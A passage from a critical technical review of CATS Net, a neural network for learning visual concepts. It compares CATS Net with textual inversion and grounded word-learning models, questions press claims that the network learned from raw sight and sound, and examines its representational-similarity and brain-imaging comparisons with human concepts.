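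Lester and colleagues also looked up which words lay nearest to their learned vectors. When they had started a vector from the name of an answer, that name usually remained among the nearest words. Otherwise, they couldn't interpret the vectors. Like CATS Net's random codes, these vectors show that a learned input can control a model very well without having a meaning that people can read.

*Textual inversion* applied the method to pictures. In *An Image is Worth One Word*, Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022) took three to five photographs of an object, such as a particular teapot, and searched for one new word vector that would make a frozen image generator reproduce it. The generator had 1.4 billion parameters and the search took 5,000 steps. Users could then put the new word into a sentence and ask for an oil painting of the teapot, or the teapot on a beach. CATS Net can't do this because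 it takes one vector at a time and outputs only Yes or No. PALAVRA, which Gal and colleagues mention, is even closer to CATS Net because it learned new words to find a particular object in pictures.

*Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) measured the length of the vectors that textual inversion produces, meaning their distance from zero. Vectors for ordinary words had a length of about 0.4, while the learned ones often exceeded 20. The learned vectors also pointed in different directions from those of related words, so one for a cat was no longer close to "cat" and "kitten". Such a vector weakens the effect of the rest of the prompt, so a request for a painting of the user's dog in a Santa hat might produce the dog without the hat. Kim and colleagues fixed much of this by holding the length constant, learning only the direction,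 and slightly favouring directions close to the ordinary word for the category.

Nothing in CATS Net's loss keeps a new vector in the region where the network already has concepts. The only term about position pushes the new vector away from the old ones. A vector outside that region might still produce correct answers on the 101 photographs. It would be easy to check whether this happens by comparing the lengths of the added vectors with those of the originals, but neither paper does so.

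The closest recent successor, *Mask to Concept* (Zhou, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), works on medical images. It uses a frozen model from Meta's *SAM 3* (2025), which outlines every object matching a short phrase or an example picture. Phrases are too vague for many medical findings, so *Mask to Concept* learns a vector from images in which someone has already drawn the outline. For polyps in the bowel, it achieved an overlap score of 76.3 per cent with one such image and 82.8 with ten (100 would mean that the predicted and true outlines coincide). The best rival scored 72.1 with one image, but part of the lead may come from the frozen model, because the rivals used Meta's earlier and weaker one. Outlining an object is much harder than answering Yes or No, and these results show that one learned vector can be enough to do it well when the frozen model is strong.

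A robotics experiment came closer to CATS Net's task but worked less well. In *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting* (Lee, Mo and Han, 2025), one learned vector stood for a particular person's cup. The researchers trained the vector on Yes/No questions about matching and non-matching pictures, while keeping a 3-billion-parameter image-and-text model frozen. The training pictures included the lookalikes that the robot would face later, and accuracy on held-out pictures passed 95 per cent for every object. The researchers then copied the vector into a robot-control model built on the same base model, with word vectors that had barely changed from the original. As the arm moved, the model's attention drifted off the cup. Lee and colleagues got better results by leaving the vector out, tinting the correct cup red in the camera image and telling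 the robot to pick up the red one.

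## Did it learn from raw sight and sound?

CATS Net never received sound, and another network, already trained with human labels, processed its images first. But Xinhua's English report of 3 March described it as forming concepts "from raw sensory data like sight and sound". The Chinese report that Liu wrote for the same agency five days earlier mentions only visual tasks.

The claim about sound seems to have originated in news coverage. On 1 March Cui (2026), in the newspaper report *新型神经网络研发成功*, wrote that the network extracts concepts from what it sees and hears. Two sentences later Cui described the human brain as distilling complex images and sounds into simple concepts, which is true of people and may be why hearing was attributed to the network. Xinhua's English report shares some odd phrases with Cui's, such as a match with human "cognitive and linguistic logic", so the two probably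 had a common source or one drew on the other. The Chinese Academy of Sciences republished the English report on its website. A day later Shah (2026), in *China develops AI neural network that mimics human thought*, written for the broadcaster ARY News, reworded the phrase as "diverse, unprocessed sensory data, such as images and sounds".

CATS Net learned only from still photographs, with no video, body or movable camera. Chen and colleagues describe it as trained solely on visual categorisation, and they propose adding hearing and language in future work. Their terms may have misled some readers, because they call the TS module "sensorimotor" and write of "sensorimotor grounding", although the network produces no movement.

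### How raw was the sight?

The backbone takes in photographs as pixels, so the system as a whole starts from something close to raw sight. But the backbone had already learned ImageNet's 1,000 categories from human labels, and the CA and TS modules then learned the same categories from the same labels, converted into Yes and No.

The first use of the labels made the second much easier. Ordinary ResNet50 picks the right category about 76 per cent of the time, so its features already contained a usable boundary around nearly every category. CATS Net had to find 20 numbers that would set up a similar boundary through its gates. The network formed this compressed code itself, but it did not have to discover that certain photographs belong together.

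The people who built ImageNet chose its categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. Because of their choices, CATS Net has about 120 vectors for kinds of dog and none for dogs in general. If they had given Norwich terriers and tractors the same label, training would have pushed a single vector to accept both.

The labels also weaken the team's contrast between CATS Net and AI models that depend on existing language. CATS Net depends on language too, though indirectly, because each of its ImageNet categories is the meaning of an English word or phrase.

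The team's second backbone, the Vision Transformer, was also trained on ImageNet's labels, so its similar accuracy shows only that CATS Net can work with a different architecture. Testing a backbone trained without labels would have shown how much CATS Net depends on them, and good label-free backbones were freely available.

The best defence of the model is that people, too, learn many categories from others. A child hears "dog" while looking at a terrier and later at a Dalmatian, and the shared word gives the child a reason to group them. Yu (2005), in *The emergence of links between lexical acquisition and object categorization*, built a computer model of this influence of words on categories. Roy and Pentland (2002), in *Learning words from sights and sounds*, likewise argued that speech supplies labels for what an infant sees. Children also have a working visual system before they say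 their first word, so starting with a trained backbone is not unreasonable in itself. On this view, ImageNet's labels replace the words a child hears from parents, and the model describes how a learner compresses and reuses a category.

This is a good defence of the CA and TS modules. It works less well for the backbone, because no child's visual system has trained on a million photographs labelled with the words the child is about to learn. CATS Net was also taught much more clearly than a child is. It got an answer with every picture, whereas in Roy and Pentland's recordings of caregivers talking to infants, only about one word in 13 referred directly to an object. The defence is also incompatible with the press claim, because a network that compresses categories people have taught it is not forming them from raw sensory data.

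### Did it generate its own concepts?

Xinhua also wrote that the network can "autonomously generate a vast array of new concepts", and Lu wrote that it does so by interacting with its environment. In the experiments, the network had no environment to interact with. The training program showed it photographs from a fixed collection, and the network's answers did not affect which photograph came next.

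A person also chose the category for every new vector and supplied labelled pictures. For the comparison with brain scans, the team made vectors for 95 more objects, again chosen in advance. CATS Net cannot detect that something unfamiliar keeps appearing in its pictures, or merge two concepts that would work better as one.

"Autonomously" fits one step, because gradient descent positions each vector without anyone specifying which categories should be close together. "A vast array" is harder to defend for 1,000 ImageNet categories, 100 from CIFAR-100 and 95 objects, all from lists that people made. In Lu's own article, Yu describes giving AI the ability to form new concepts autonomously as something for the future.

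### Learning words from speech and pictures

Several other systems have come much closer to what Xinhua described. The task is hard, as Räsänen (2026) explains in *Computational modeling of early language learning from acoustic speech and audiovisual input*, a review of computer models of how infants learn language. Speech has no dependable gaps between words, and the same word sounds different with every speaker and occasion. A learner has to find the words, recognise them despite this variation and connect them to things. These problems are hard to solve separately. For example, the vowels in "bit" and "bat" count as different sounds of English only because swapping them changes the meaning, so a learner who knows no meanings has trouble telling which differences matter.

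Roy and Pentland's program, CELL, worked on these problems together. Roy and Pentland recorded six caregivers playing with infants of 8 to 11 months, one toy at a time, without asking the caregivers to teach any words. There were 42 toys of seven kinds, including balls, shoes and trucks, and each caregiver produced about 1,300 utterances. A camera on a robot arm photographed the toys separately, from many angles. CELL received each utterance with 15 pictures of the toy in play, but no transcript or toy names.

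The program searched its last five utterances for stretches of speech that recurred with similar shapes. It then kept the pairs of sound A and shape V that had high *mutual information*,

I(A; V) = Σ P(a, v) log₂ [P(a, v) / (P(a) P(v))],

where a and v are 1 if the sound or shape is present and 0 if it is absent, and the sum runs over all four combinations. Suppose CELL has stored 100 pairs. The sound "dog" occurs in 20 of them, a dog shape in 20, and both together in 18. Chance alone would bring them together in only 4, and the mutual information is 0.49 bits. If "yeah" also occurs in 20 pairs but coincides with the dog shape in just 4, the mutual information is 0. CELL would keep "dog" and drop "yeah".

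Roy and Pentland checked the 15 strongest pairs for each caregiver, leaving aside imitated noises such as engine sounds. On average, 72 per cent contained a single English word, give or take a consonant at either end, and 57 per cent paired it with the right kind of object. A version that learned from sound alone scored 31 and 13 per cent. The pictures therefore helped CELL find the words as well as their meanings. Its input was not entirely raw, because the part that recognised speech sounds had learned from recordings that people had transcribed, and each toy stood alone against a plain background.

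Harwath, Recasens and colleagues (2018), in *Jointly Discovering Visual Objects and Spoken Words from Raw Sensory Input*, did without the transcripts and used photographs of ordinary scenes. They had 402,385 photographs, each with a recording, about ten seconds long on average, of someone describing it. One network turned the photograph into a grid of vectors **I**, one for each row r and column c, and another turned the recording into a sequence of vectors **A**, one for each of T moments. In the version that worked best, the match between picture and recording was

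S(I, A) = (1/T) Σₜ maxᵣ,꜀ (**I**ᵣ,꜀ · **A**ₜ).

For each moment of speech, this takes the best-matching place in the picture and then averages over the recording. While the speaker says "bridge", for example, the score can come from the part of the photograph that shows one. Training compared each true pair with impostors, using the loss

max(0, S(I, A′) − S(I, A) + 1) + max(0, S(I′, A) − S(I, A) + 1),

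where A′ is a recording that belongs to another photograph and I′ a photograph that belongs to another recording. The loss reaches zero when the true pair scores at least 1 higher than either impostor. Like CATS Net, these networks learned from matches and mismatches. But CATS Net's matches depended on people sorting photographs into categories, while here it was enough to know which recording went with which photograph.

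Given a new recording and 1,000 photographs, the networks placed the right photograph in their top ten 31.4 per cent of the time, against 1 per cent for guessing. When Harwath and colleagues started the image network from weights trained on ImageNet's labels, the figure nearly doubled, to 60.4 per cent. CATS Net had a different task, but it always used an image network trained on labels. With machine transcripts in place of speech, and no ImageNet weights, the score was 54.7 per cent.

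Categories did appear in the networks trained without labels. Harwath and colleagues looked for the pictures and words that most strongly activated each of the 1,024 dimensions the two networks shared. For some dimensions, such as those for "building", "water" and "flower", the pictures and words matched well. Other matches were looser, and one dimension that responded to the word "rock" responded to pictures of mountains in general. Human categories still entered through the spoken descriptions, since people mention what their language has words for. Children encounter categories in much the same way, mixed into continuous speech and never marked as the right answer.

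Vong and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, used far less data. They trained a network on 61 hours of recordings from a head-mounted camera that one child wore at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. Training brought the vector for a video frame closer to the vector for what someone was saying at the time, and moved it away from the vectors for other utterances. Despite the paper's title, the network received typed transcripts, not sound. It came closer than CATS Net to learning from raw sight, because its image network had learned only from this child's video, without labels.

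In the test, the network saw four pictures and had to choose the one that matched a word. It was right 61.6 per cent of the time over 22 categories, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Vong and Lake (2026) note in *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning* that CLIP, a much larger model trained on pictures and text from the web, scored only 66.7 per cent on the same test. The pictures for some categories, such as "floor" and "hand", are ambiguous.

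One child's recordings might have been unusually easy to learn from, so Vong and Lake repeated the experiment with all three children in the same video collection. This time, software transcribed the speech. They trained separate networks on each child's recordings. They tested the networks on unseen video from the same child, using 41 categories, and then on photographs of objects against a white background. They also used CLIP to count how many training frames clearly matched what someone was saying.

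| Child | Hours of video | Clearly matching pairs | Accuracy, own video | Accuracy, white background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 221 | 9,320 | 51% | 36–37% |
| A | 141 | 3,223 | 43% | 30% |
| Y | 137 | 3,514 | 49% | 28% |

Guessing would score 25 per cent in both tests, so the networks learned something from every child. On the white-background photographs, the networks for A and Y were barely better than guessing, which suggests that much of what they had learned applied only to familiar surroundings. Vong and Lake think the number of clearly matching pairs explains the differences between the children. The table supports this only loosely, since S, the child from the 2024 study, had almost three times as many such pairs as Y but scored just two points higher, while A and Y had similar numbers of pairs but their scores differed by six points.

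### Sight and sound without labels

*Self-supervised* models take their training signal from the data itself. As Räsänen describes it, the program hides part of a picture or recording, the network predicts the missing part, and the program uses the error to correct the network's weights. The same method can link the senses by training the network to predict visual input from sound. *MJEPA* (2026) and *LeAVJEPA* (2026) apply self-supervised learning to sight and sound together. Both models predict an internal representation of the missing part instead of its exact pixels or sound wave. They are much closer than CATS Net to what Xinhua described.

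*VeS* (2025) returns to Harwath and colleagues' problem with noisy recordings in several Indian languages, using neither text nor marks showing where objects are. One version compared an average of the whole recording with an average of the whole picture. Another matched small pieces of speech with small pieces of the picture. It ranked the right picture first 59 per cent more often than the first version did, and could also locate objects that a speaker named. In the 2018 study, the comparable gain from matching each moment of speech to its best place in the picture was about 25 per cent. But *VeS* kept its image network frozen, so, like CATS Net, it relied on earlier training for much of its ability to process images.

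Label-free training now works very well for vision alone. Vong and Lake trained their image networks with DINO, a method in which a network is given different crops of the same picture and learns to produce matching outputs for them. *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025) reports that a DINO network reached 80.1 per cent on ImageNet after researchers added a single layer trained on labels. The ResNet50 in CATS Net, trained entirely with labels, reached 76 per cent, although the DINO network had a newer and heavier design. Maps of the parts of a picture that the DINO network weights most heavily also closely resemble outlines of the objects, though no one had marked those outlines.

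Its successor *DINOv3* (2025), with 7 billion parameters, reached 96.0 per cent on CIFAR-100 in the same way, choosing among all 100 categories, and 92.4 per cent on a collection of bird species. Categories do emerge without labels, in the sense that pictures of the same category already lie close together among the features. If they did not, the single added layer could not score this well, because it can draw only flat boundaries between categories.

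Label-free training does not determine which groupings should count as concepts, however. The features that separate bird species in *DINOv3* also sort scenes (81.1 per cent) and textures (87.2 per cent), so one photograph belongs to many groups. The added layer needs labels to pick out the groups that people have names for. CATS Net could use *DINOv3* as its backbone, and its Yes/No labels would then be needed only to select those groups. A parent's words do roughly the same for a child, so the defence that people also learn categories from others would then apply to the whole network.

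## Are its concepts organised like human ones?

ImageNet's labels don't show which of its 1,000 categories are more alike than others. CATS Net is trained without any explicit information that an apple is more similar to a pear than to a tractor, and its vectors for all three start at random points. If the vectors for "apple" and "pear" end up close together, that similarity came from the pictures. Chen and colleagues looked for this kind of organisation in the concept space, then compared it with two descriptions of how people organise concepts.

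Only 1,000 points in the concept space of an ImageNet network are concept vectors. To see what the space between them does, the team picked 1,000 random points, gave each one to the network as if it were a concept, and counted the Yes answers for every category. *Functional entropy* turns these counts into a single number,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, with pᵢ = cᵢ / Σ cⱼ,

where cᵢ is the number of Yes answers to pictures of category i, and pᵢ is that category's share of all the Yes answers. H is low when the Yes answers fall on a few categories and high when they spread evenly.

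With four categories (terrier, cat, bus and tulip) and 50 pictures of each, one point in the space might get a Yes for 45 terriers and 5 cats. The shares are 0.9 and 0.1, so H is 0.33 (with natural logarithms). If another point gets a Yes for 25 pictures of each kind, its H is 1.39, the maximum for four categories. The exponential of H can serve as a count of the categories a point responds to, which is about 1.4 for the first point and 4 for the second.

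The values were clearly lower in the trained space than in a random baseline, so even points that stand for no category switch on a fairly specialised detector. Chen and colleagues show this in a graph but give no average for either group. They call the baseline random in the text but the "task-solving parameter space" in the caption, so it is unclear what they randomised.

Entropy doesn't measure whether the categories a point accepts are related in meaning, so a point that accepts terriers and buses scores the same as one that accepts terriers and cats. Another test partly addresses this. The team tested the 20 points that have a 1 in one position and zeros elsewhere, and sorted the Yes answers into five broad groups: mammals, other animals, instruments in a wide sense, other artefacts and everything else. Before training, each point responded to all five groups about equally. Afterwards,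 each responded more to some groups than to others. The published graph covers one network, chosen at random from the 30.

### Families and false relatives

The arrangement is clearest in the smaller CIFAR-100 collection. Chen and colleagues grouped its 100 concept vectors by *hierarchical clustering*, which joins the two vectors with the smallest angle between them, then the next closest vectors or groups, until all are joined. People, animals, trees, fruit, furniture and vehicles each formed clusters, though the training labels did not include these broader categories.

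Other links have little to do with what kind of thing something is. The network places snakes near worms, which have a similar shape, sweet peppers near sunflowers, which have a similar colour, and mushrooms near snails, which share a background. Palm tree, cloud and sea go together because they appear in the same photographs, as do tulip and butterfly. A person might also connect a tulip with a butterfly, but would know that one feeds on the other, whereas a garden behind both is enough for the network to link them.

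The training task makes both kinds of link likely. Categories that look alike can use similar gates, and because the wrong vectors are chosen at random, training does little to move snakes and worms apart.

Chen and colleagues drew one such map for a teacher network and another for its student, then adjusted them by hand to line up matching clusters. The calculation determined the clusters, but the maps look alike partly because of how they were drawn. The researchers don't report how often a category's nearest neighbour belongs to the same family. This would have been easy to count, because CIFAR-100 already groups its categories into 20 families of five.

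### Comparing two arrangements

A map of clusters can look sensible to the people who made it, so the team used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to measure how similar the network's concepts are to human ones. RSA makes this comparison possible even though a concept vector has 20 numbers, a human description may have 49 or 65, and nobody knows which number in one corresponds to which in the other. *Multi-voxel pattern analysis for developmental cognitive neuroscientists* explains the idea using Madison, Wisconsin, and São Paulo. The cities differ enormously in size, but one can still compare their layouts, for instance by checking whether places that are close together in one are also close together in the other.

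RSA therefore compares distances instead of positions. The researcher puts the distances between all pairs of items within each system into a table, called a *dissimilarity matrix*, and then compares the tables (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014, *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*). Chen and colleagues calculated each entry as 1 minus the correlation between two items' lists of numbers, so identical lists get 0, unrelated lists get 1 and opposite lists get 2.

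Four objects make six pairs. The values here are invented, and rank 1 marks the most similar pair.

| Pair | People | Rank | Network | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, pear | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Bus, train | 0.3 | 2 | 0.8 | 3 |
| Pear, bus | 1.1 | 3 | 0.9 | 4 |
| Apple, bus | 1.2 | 4 | 0.7 | 2 |
| Apple, train | 1.3 | 5 | 1.1 | 6 |
| Pear, train | 1.4 | 6 | 1.0 | 5 |

The network puts the apple too close to the bus, perhaps because both were red in the pictures. *Spearman's correlation* compares only the ranks. With d for the difference between a pair's two ranks and n for the number of pairs, it is

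ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 48/210 = 0.77.

A value of 1 means both systems put the pairs in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The absolute distances don't affect the result, so it doesn't matter that the network's values cover a narrower range.

### Two descriptions of human concepts

SPOSE49, the first of the team's two yardsticks, comes from an odd-one-out task. In *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior*, Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019) showed people three photographs without captions and asked which object was least like the other two. The third object changes what counts as similar. A tomato goes with milk when the other picture is a table, because both are food. When the other pictures are a lipstick and a rock, the tomato may go with the lipstick because both are red, or with the rock because people can throw both.

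The researchers collected 1.45 million answers about 1,854 objects, roughly one in 700 of the possible triplets. They then gave every object a list of numbers **x** and adjusted the lists until they predicted the answers. The similarity of objects i and j is S_ij = **x**ᵢ · **x**ⱼ, and the probability that people pair them when k is the third object is

P = exp(S_ij) / (exp(S_ij) + exp(S_ik) + exp(S_jk)).

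If tomato and milk have a similarity of 3 and the other two pairs have 1 each, the model predicts that 79 per cent of people will pick the table as the odd one out.

The numbers were readable because none could be negative and a penalty pushed as many as possible to zero. The model started with 90 dimensions and ended with 49, and half the objects use no more than 14 of them. In *Revealing the multidimensional mental representations of natural objects underlying human similarity judgements* (2020), Hebart, Zheng and colleagues published the 49 dimensions that Chen and colleagues later used, and found that people can accurately rate objects along them. The 2019 version of the model picked the odd one out correctly 63.7 per cent of the time. Guessing would score 33 per cent, and no model could score above about 67 per cent because people disagree with each other. For 48 test objects, the model's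 predicted similarities correlated at 0.90 with those measured from people.

The number 49 depends on the amount of data and the method. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* applies the same approach to 4.70 million answers and finds 66 dimensions. *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026) uses a method that predicts the same answers almost as well with only 35. SPOSE49 also describes an average person. When people saw the same triplet again a little later, they repeated their own answer about 86 per cent of the time, far more often than they agreed with one another.

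The team's other measure, Binder65, comes from *Toward a brain-based componential semantic representation* (2016). In it, Binder, Conant and colleagues argued that features such as "has wings" are poor building blocks for concepts, because a wing is itself a concept that needs explaining. They listed 65 kinds of experience that distinguishable brain systems probably process, including colour, taste, pain, movement of the arms, duration and fear. They asked 1,743 people to rate, from 0 to 6, how strongly they associated each one with a given word. After quality checks, each of the 535 words had about 29 sets of ratings. *Improving Interpretability of Lexical Semantic Change with Neurobiological Features* (2026) gives the examples of "coffee", which scores high on taste and smell, and "dog", which scores high on sound and on movement like that of a living thing.

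These ratings separated word categories much better than vectors calculated from text. But the 65 attributes overlap. "Pleasant" and "happy" received nearly the same ratings, and 16 combined factors account for 81 per cent of the variation.

### A weak match that averaging strengthens

ImageNet-1k and the collection behind SPOSE49 share 334 objects, and Binder65 values were available for 332 of them, giving 54,946 pairs of objects. Chen and colleagues calculated a dissimilarity matrix for each of their 30 networks, and another from the average of all 30.

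| Compared with | Average of the 30 matrices | Single networks, 95% confidence interval for the mean |
|---|---|---|
| SPOSE49 | 0.29 | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Binder65 | 0.14 | 0.03 to 0.04 |

These correlations are unlikely to be due to chance. For the averaged matrices, the team used a *Mantel test*, which shuffles the objects in one matrix many times and counts how often the shuffled version correlates with the other matrix as strongly as the original did. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 shuffles did.

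The match is statistically significant but not strong. If the values roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.29 means that the averaged networks and SPOSE49 would agree about 60% of the time on which of two randomly chosen pairs of objects is more alike. A single network would agree with SPOSE49 about 52% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Averaging raises the figure because each matrix mixes something that all the networks share with something that depends on its random start. The shared part survives the averaging, while the accidental parts largely cancel. If a single network correlates at r₁ with the human matrix, and two networks correlate at r̄ with each other, then the average of n networks correlates with the human matrix at

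r₁ × √(n / (1 + (n − 1) r̄)).

The same formula can be used in reverse to estimate r̄. An increase from 0.065 to 0.29 with 30 networks implies an r̄ of about 0.02, and the Binder65 figures imply about 0.03. These estimates are rough because the published intervals are rounded and the formula is exact only for ordinary correlations, not rank correlations. But they suggest that two CATS Nets trained on the same photographs and labels arrange these objects almost independently of each other.

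The random start is probably the reason. The frozen random vectors showed that the task requires little order, so much of each arrangement may be left over from that start.

By the same formula, the correlation with SPOSE49 would approach r₁/√r̄, or roughly 0.5, as the number of networks grows. What the networks have in common is therefore fairly human-like, though each contains only a little of it. Chen and colleagues conclude that CATS Net generated a concept space similar to human conceptual organisation, which is a reasonable description of this common tendency but generous if applied to any single network.

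The team also grouped the networks by similarity. Fourteen formed a "high-consensus" group, whose match with Binder65 was 0.11 higher than that of the other 16. The team compares this to evolution, in which different nervous systems arrive at similar solutions. Random variation could also explain the result. Networks with less of it in their matrices will resemble one another more, and will also more closely resemble anything that their shared part resembles. The gap of 0.11 is too large to come from the single-network figures in the table, which have a standard deviation of only about 0.01, so it must come from a different calculation, probably one that first removes the influence of the backbone's features.

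The backbone matters here because an ordinary image classifier already arranges objects in a partly human way. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) ran VGG-16, a standard network trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories, through 20 million rounds of the odd-one-out game. They fitted dimensions to its choices as they did for people, and the resulting similarities correlated at 0.55 with the human ones. This isn't directly comparable with 0.29, because they used different pictures, more objects and a different kind of correlation. But it shows that a network can get a human-like arrangement from ImageNet without a CA module. A fair test would compare ResNet50's own features with SPOSE49 on the same 332 objects, but Chen and colleagues don't report that figure. If the features scored above 0.29,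 the concept vectors would have lost some of the human-like order that the backbone supplied.

Mahner and colleagues also examined the dimensions behind the single number, and found that most of the human ones concerned what an object is, while VGG-16's tended to concern how it looks. One of VGG-16's dimensions seemed to stand for animals but also responded strongly to cages and mesh. CATS Net's link between mushrooms and snails also seems to be based on appearance.

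### Emotion and time, by way of text

Chen and colleagues found that their networks matched Binder65's visual attributes and also groups of attributes about space, time and emotion. They take this as a sign that CATS Net can capture abstract dimensions, which would be surprising for a network trained only on photographs.

However, the Binder65 values in the comparison were calculated from word vectors, not rated by people. Human ratings cover only 535 words, and *Deriving Contextualised Semantic Features from BERT (and Other Transformer Model) Embeddings* (2020) notes that this severely limits their use. To fill the gap, Chen and colleagues correlated the word vector for each object with the word vector for each attribute. The score for "apple" on taste, for example, is the correlation between the vectors for "apple" and "taste".

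The attribute names make this shortcut riskier. In Binder and colleagues' list, "drive" means something that motivates a person, "high" means high-pitched, and "head" refers to actions with the face, mouth or tongue. The word vectors reflect every use of these words. "Truck" probably scores well on "drive" because people drive trucks, and "mountain" on "high" because mountains are tall.

The team could have made better estimates. *A Neurobiologically Motivated Analysis of Distributional Semantic Models* (2018) also starts from word vectors, but it uses the human ratings to learn how to convert them into attribute values, then checks the results on words left out of the learning. The ratings are free to download from the Medical College of Wisconsin. Binder and colleagues' nouns include many animals, tools, instruments and vehicles, so they probably include some of the 332 objects, and the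 team could have tested its shortcut on those.

As it stands, the 0.14 mainly measures agreement with patterns in text. The team also measured that agreement directly, and found that the distances between CATS Net's vectors correlated at 0.24 (confidence interval 0.15 to 0.37) with those between Word2Vec vectors for the category names, apparently on the 100 CIFAR-100 categories. This is interesting because one set of vectors came from photographs and the other from sentences. But since both comparisons mainly measure agreement with text, Binder65 and Word2Vec are not two independent confirmations. Text also reflects experience only indirectly. *The Primacy of Experience in Language Processing* argues that the contexts in which words appear can carry only a fraction of what the senses supply when a person learns a concept.

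Even genuine ratings wouldn't settle the matter, because non-visual attributes correlate with visible ones. In Binder and colleagues' data, people associated living things more strongly than artefacts with anger, disgust, fear and surprise, and animals more strongly with fear than either plants or tools. A network that separates animals from tools by appearance alone will therefore partly match the emotional attributes. Testing whether CATS Net captures anything about fear would require comparing it with people within a single category, for example by checking whether its vectors separate snakes and spiders from rabbits and butterflies beyond what their appearance explains.

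SPOSE49 is thus the better evidence. Its numbers come from human choices about photographs of the objects, and it gave the higher correlation.

### Naming the dimensions

People could read a concept vector directly if one of its 20 numbers rose for food and another for tools. To look for such meanings, Chen and colleagues compared each of the 49 dimensions of SPOSE49 with each of the 30 networks, correlating it with all 20 of the network's dimensions and keeping the highest correlation. This correlation passed the threshold of 0.107 in almost all the networks for four SPOSE49 dimensions: metal or tool, food, furniture, and long and thin.

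A correlation of 0.107 over 332 objects is the usual limit for significance at the 5 per cent level, but only for a single correlation chosen in advance. The best of 20 has 20 chances to pass. If the 20 are independent and unrelated to food, the probability that at least one passes is

1 − 0.975²⁰ = 0.40

when only positive correlations count, as "highest" implies, and

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

when strong negative ones count as well. By chance alone, then, between 12 and 19 of the 30 networks would pass for a typical dimension. A threshold that allows for 20 attempts would be about 0.17.

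The finding is weaker after this correction, but it still holds. If each network had a 64 per cent chance of passing by luck, 28 or more of 30 would pass only about once in 4,000 times. The four dimensions shown were selected from 49, but four such results would still be very unlikely by luck. The networks reliably carry some information about whether a thing is food, furniture, metallic or long and thin.

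It doesn't follow that any one of the 20 numbers represents food. A correlation of 0.2 would easily pass the test while leaving 96 per cent of the variation unexplained. The individual numbers are also largely arbitrary. The CA module's first layer mixes all 20, so rotating the concept space and adjusting that layer's weights to match would change the numbers but leave the network's answers exactly the same. SPOSE49 avoids this because its numbers can't be negative and are mostly zero, which fixes the axes; CATS Net's training has no such restriction. When Zheng and colleagues repeated their SPOSE49 fit from new random starts, about 39 of the 49 dimensions reappeared with a correlation of at least 0.8.

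A better test would fit a formula that predicts an object's food score from all 20 numbers in its concept vector, then try it on objects left out of the fitting. Rotating the space would not change the result, and the test would not involve picking a best match.

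## Does the network work like the brain?

Chen and colleagues liken two parts of CATS Net to systems in the human brain. They compared the concept vectors with the ventral occipitotemporal cortex (VOTC), a region on the underside of the back of the brain that people use to recognise objects by sight. They compared the CA module with the semantic-control network, a group of regions that researchers think selects the knowledge a person needs for a task. Both comparisons gave correlations above zero. The VOTC result is fair evidence that the vectors have something in common with human object vision. Because the people in the scanner did the same simple task throughout, the other result is only weak evidence about semantic control.

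### Knowledge and its control

The idea that separate systems hold knowledge and control its use comes from work that Lambon Ralph, Jefferies and colleagues (2017) reviewed in *The neural and computational bases of semantic cognition*. They illustrate control with a person making a cheese and chutney sandwich with one knife. The person uses it to open the packet, cut the bread, spread the butter and scoop out the chutney, and each step depends on a different property of the knife. To scoop, the person has to ignore what knives are normally for and use this one as a spoon.

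Brain damage can harm either system while largely sparing the other. People with semantic dementia gradually lose the knowledge itself. People with semantic aphasia, which can follow a stroke, still have the knowledge but can't reliably direct their use of it. Both groups often fail to name a picture of a tiger. Hearing the sound "t" often helps people with aphasia say "tiger", but hearing "l" often leads them to say "lion". Neither sound helps people with dementia name the picture.

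*The neural correlates of semantic control revisited* (Jackson, 2021) pooled 87 brain-imaging studies to locate the control system. Each study compared a harder task about meaning with an easier one. The harder task might involve a weak association, the rarer meaning of an ambiguous word, or a tempting wrong answer. It produced extra activity mainly in the lower part of the left frontal lobe, the rear of the left temporal lobe, and an area where the two frontal lobes face each other. These regions overlap only partly with the *multiple-demand network*, which becomes more active when almost any kind of task gets harder. Chen and colleagues took their semantic-control regions from Jackson's map and used the multiple-demand network for comparison.

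Lambon Ralph and colleagues place the centre of the knowledge system in a hub near the front of the temporal lobes, which combines what a person has learned through all the senses. In their theory, regions such as the VOTC supply the visual part. The area that Chen and colleagues examined does not include the hub, so even a perfect match there would link the concept vectors only to how things look. A network trained on photographs could not be expected to learn more than that.

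### Ninety-five pictures

The brain scans come from 29 native Mandarin speakers aged 18 to 32. They named pictures of 95 objects aloud: 32 animals, 35 small artefacts that people handle, and 28 large artefacts that people don't handle. Each picture appeared on a white background for 0.8 seconds, followed by a gap of 2.7 to 14.7 seconds. Everyone went through the full set six times. Three people moved their heads too much, leaving 26 for the analysis.

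The scanner measures changes in blood oxygen in blocks of tissue about 3 millimetres across, called *voxels*. Blood oxygen rises and falls with the activity of nerve cells. For each person and object, the researchers estimated how strongly every voxel responded. Within a region, the responses to each object form a list of numbers, and comparing the lists for all 95 objects gives a dissimilarity matrix with 4,465 pairs.

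To get vectors for the same objects, the team froze the weights of its 30 ImageNet networks and fitted 95 new vectors in each. It repeated this 100 times per network and averaged the resulting matrices, so that differences caused by the random starting points would largely cancel out. The paper describes only one picture per object, so the vector for "cat" was apparently fitted to the same picture that people saw. The comparison therefore can't separate the concept of a cat from the appearance of that particular cat.

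The researchers built the CA module's matrices from the gates that each vector produced, mainly the 2,048 in the first layer (CA1). They correlated each network's matrix with each person's and averaged the correlations over the 26 people, which gave 30 values per comparison, one for each network.

| Part of CATS Net | Brain region | Average correlation | Noise ceiling | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
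| Concept vectors | VOTC | 0.04 | 0.25 | 16% |
| CA1 gates | Semantic-control network | 0.02 | 0.24 | 8% |
| CA1 gates | Multiple-demand network | 0.01 | 0.27 | 4% |

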